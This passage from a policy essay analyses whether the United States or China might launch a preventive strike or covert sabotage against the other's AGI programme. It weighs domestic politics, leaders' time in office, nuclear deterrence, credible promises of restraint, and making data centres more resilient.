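If that happened, the president would depend on other people to say how serious it was. In the RAND exercise, participants had to decide whether to believe an American company's claim to have reached AGI. Companies know more about the technology than most officials do, but they also gain from a sense of urgency, which can bring government contracts, cheaper energy and lighter regulation. In 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million each. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote about the importance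 of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals".

American AI companies probably favour a race more than an attack. They own the data centres that China would hit in return, and Hendrycks and colleagues think nobody can currently defend buildings above ground against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as long. The companies are therefore more likely to lobby for export controls and subsidies than for air strikes. Covert sabotage might worry them less, especially if their executives didn't know about it.

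Critics of the AI companies would not all oppose an attack either, and in a crisis the people most worried about AI could give the president opposite advice. Someone who fears that superintelligence could kill everyone may think sabotage is better than letting any country finish building it. Others with the same fear want agreements. Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, calls in his essay for shared safety standards, auditing and verification. He warns that a government that thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel forced to strike first.

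Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Congress is likely to distrust another war started by Trump, and most of the public will share that distrust after the war with Iran. This would mainly constrain open attacks, because Congress cannot vote against sabotage that it hears about only afterwards. Democrats might also be slower to oppose an operation against a Chinese laboratory than they were to oppose bombing Tehran, because hostility to China is less partisan than hostility to Iran.

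The American armed forces would probably resist an open strike more firmly than they resisted the war with Iran. Every problem General Caine warned about then would be worse against China, and the war has used up weapons the United States would need in the Pacific.

Trump's diplomacy with Xi is a further obstacle. The two discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for more talks, according to CNAS. Trump presents his relationship with Xi as an achievement, and an attack would damage it. But he attacked Iran while negotiations were under way, so talks alone are weak protection. He has more reason to keep talking to China than he had with Iran, because China can destroy American cities.

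### China

Chinese leaders have a better reason than American leaders to worry about falling behind, but they seem less convinced that AGI will decide the competition. CNAS describes China's approach as a messy mix in which AGI is becoming a higher priority but is a less central goal than it is in Silicon Valley. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the most capable model. China could also gain influence abroad by giving its models away.

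*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that more of China's influential figures doubt that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence. This scepticism makes a preventive attack less likely today, but it could disappear quickly. The paper also expects China to follow American progress closely and to have the spies to do it well. If the doubters are wrong, Chinese leaders may discover the danger late, when the expected shift in power looks both large and near, which according to the standard theory is the worst time for a declining state to discover it.

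Outsiders know little about who would brief Xi on a rival's AI programme. In February 2025 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek and an open believer in AGI, attended a meeting that Xi held with business leaders. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a university professor, lectured the Politburo on AI. Neither event shows whom Xi would listen to in a crisis. The intelligence services would probably matter more then than scientists or companies.

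Fear of giving Xi bad news could weaken the motive for an attack if officials hide how far China has fallen behind, or strengthen it if they hide the risk that an attack might fail. The purges in the army are a reason to worry that officials would hide that risk. Scientists and companies that depend on state support have a reason to exaggerate their own progress, while an intelligence agency that wants a larger role might exaggerate the American threat.

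A country that is behind may still not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, steal or copy the results, and then use them more effectively. Sabotaging those companies would interrupt the research that China wanted to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

A country that expects to lose decisively may accept damage to itself in order to slow its rival. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power for AI and China has 40. If China destroys half of the American total and the United States destroys half of China's in return, the gap falls from 60 units to 30. Mueller compares this to a chess player who trades a rook for the opponent's queen. He also cites Japan, which started a disastrous war out of desperation in 1941. China's own entry into the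 Korean War is another warning.

Xi would have fewer people to persuade than an American president, and no legislators or journalists would question him about secret sabotage. A missile attack on the American mainland would be far harder, because American leaders might mistake it for the start of a nuclear war. The purges have also left Xi with commanders he may not trust in a long conflict.

An attack on AI facilities is perhaps more likely during a war over Taiwan than as a separate decision. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and data centres and power plants would be useful targets in a war that began for other reasons. *Red Kraken*, a war game run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), started with a Taiwan crisis in 2027, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing. CSIS describes Beijing preparing cyberattacks on American transport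 networks to delay the arrival of forces and put political pressure on the president. A government with access to those networks could probably also reach a data centre's power supply. In such a war, AI would be one reason to choose a target, and it would be hard to tell afterwards whether the motive had been preventive.

### When the power shift comes within one leader's time in office

A short time in office normally discourages preventive war. In the two-period example, a leader attacks only if they give the second period a weight of more than about 0.71. A leader who is sure to be in office when power shifts gives that period full weight, so this restraint disappears. Nobody has tested this calculation on decisions about AI, so applying it to AGI is an inference.

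The timing of the shift in power determines whether Trump and Xi would still be in office to face it. In 2025, Brundage forecast that AI would be able to do most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. On Brundage's timetable, both Xi and Trump, who is due to leave office in January 2029, would face the shift. On Mueller's, Trump could leave it to his successors, and Xi would probably face it only if he stayed on beyond a fourth term ending in 2032. If Xi thinks he has an 80% chance of still being in power when the shift comes, he would give the second period a weight of at least 0.8, even if he cares about nothing after he leaves.

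Doubt about AGI can restrain a leader when domestic politics does not. Suppose a leader who is certain to stay in office puts the chance of the expected shift in power at *q*. If the shift does not happen, the country keeps its 0.7 chance of winning a later war and can secure 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 in the second period. Peace is then worth up to 1 + 0.5(1 − *q*), while war now is still worth 1.2, so the leader attacks only if *q* is above 0.6. A leader who thinks the predictions about AGI are as likely to be wrong as right would keep the peace.

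Nuclear weapons restrain even a leader who has no doubts. That leader values war only 0.2 units more than peace, so if nuclear retaliation would do 50 units of damage, a 0.4% chance of it is enough to cancel the advantage. The calculation would change for a leader who thought that losing the race meant national destruction, because waiting would then carry a catastrophic risk too. So it matters whether leaders accept Fearon's argument that a country with secure nuclear forces can survive a rival's AGI.

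Disbelief and a short time in office do little to prevent sabotage, because the country carrying it out loses so little. Suppose a country would lose 0.02 by launching a covert operation with a one-in-three chance of preventing the shift in the second period. Success would save the 0.5 that the country would otherwise lose, so the operation is worth about 0.17 on average to a leader who gives that period full weight. A leader who gave it a weight of only 0.13 would still gain. The approach of AGI therefore changes the calculation most for open but limited strikes, where the losses are too great for a leader who will soon leave office but may seem bearable to one who expects to face the consequences of waiting.

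### Could either country make a credible promise of restraint?

Two promises might reduce the danger of an attack. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a US promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. The second promise directly addresses the commitment problem, because if China believed it, China would have less reason to attack before the United States finished building such AI.

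Patell and Guest identify two difficulties with the promise. First, gaining power may make it worthless. Suppose an aggressive president valued dominating China at 100 and the reputation lost by breaking the promise at 10. That president would make the promise, wait until the United States had the advantage, and then break it. Making a large sacrifice in advance would not help, because an aggressive government would gladly do the same to avoid an attack in the meantime. Second, intentions change. A new president may not feel bound by the old one's word, and the same president may become more ambitious once domination is possible.

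Democratic institutions are supposed to hold leaders to their word by punishing those who break it. But American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to gain from it. Patell and Guest therefore suggest giving Congress a larger role, starting with a law that requires the president to consult it before using force against another country. This would at least give members who disagreed a chance to object before an attack.

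Depending on its wording, such a law might not cover an attack by AI-enabled weapons. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An AI-enabled attack might involve no troops and end within a day. The rules on covert action also set no fixed deadline for telling the intelligence committees when a president gives no advance notice. The president can also keep the full committees uninformed beyond 180 days by declaring that extraordinary circumstances continue. Patell and Guest suggest setting a fixed deadline, ending the 180-day exception and informing more committees.

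The war with Iran makes these reforms less reassuring. Chinese officials have watched a president start a war without a vote, ignore a resolution that both chambers passed, and claim that a ceasefire restarted the legal time limit. They have little reason to think that a duty to consult would stop him. Congress's control of funding would work too slowly to prevent a quick attack.

Other measures would rely less on Congress. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave, but developers cannot yet guarantee that the systems will comply. The United States could also keep some of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. No American government is likely to agree to that soon. Patell and Guest call such ideas speculative.

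A promise can be useful even if it is only partly believed. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 90% chance that AI can bring decisive power, an 80% chance that the United States will get it first, and a 70% chance that it would use that power to destroy their government. The combined risk is about 50%. If a preventive war would be 40% as bad for China as that outcome, its leaders would attack. If a promise lowered the 70% estimate to 50%, the combined risk would fall to 36%, and they would wait. Modest reforms could therefore prevent an attack when Chinese leaders are close to undecided, though they would not reassure leaders who were certain of American hostility.

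China would find it harder to use its institutions in this way. No court or legislature can punish Xi for breaking a promise, and he has already removed his own term limit. His advantage is that he may still be in power to keep his word, whereas an American president who promises restraint in 2027 will be out of office by early 2029. But Xi has no named successor, so his promise would be reliable only while he is healthy enough to rule.

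Some protections against attack don't require the two countries to trust each other. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry better able to survive an attack instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr also recommends spreading out data centres, hiding some of them and improving cyber security. These measures conflict with MAIM, which depends on both countries remaining easy to sabotage. They would also reduce the appeal of the kind of attack that domestic politics does least to prevent, though the companies that own the data centres might resist paying for them.
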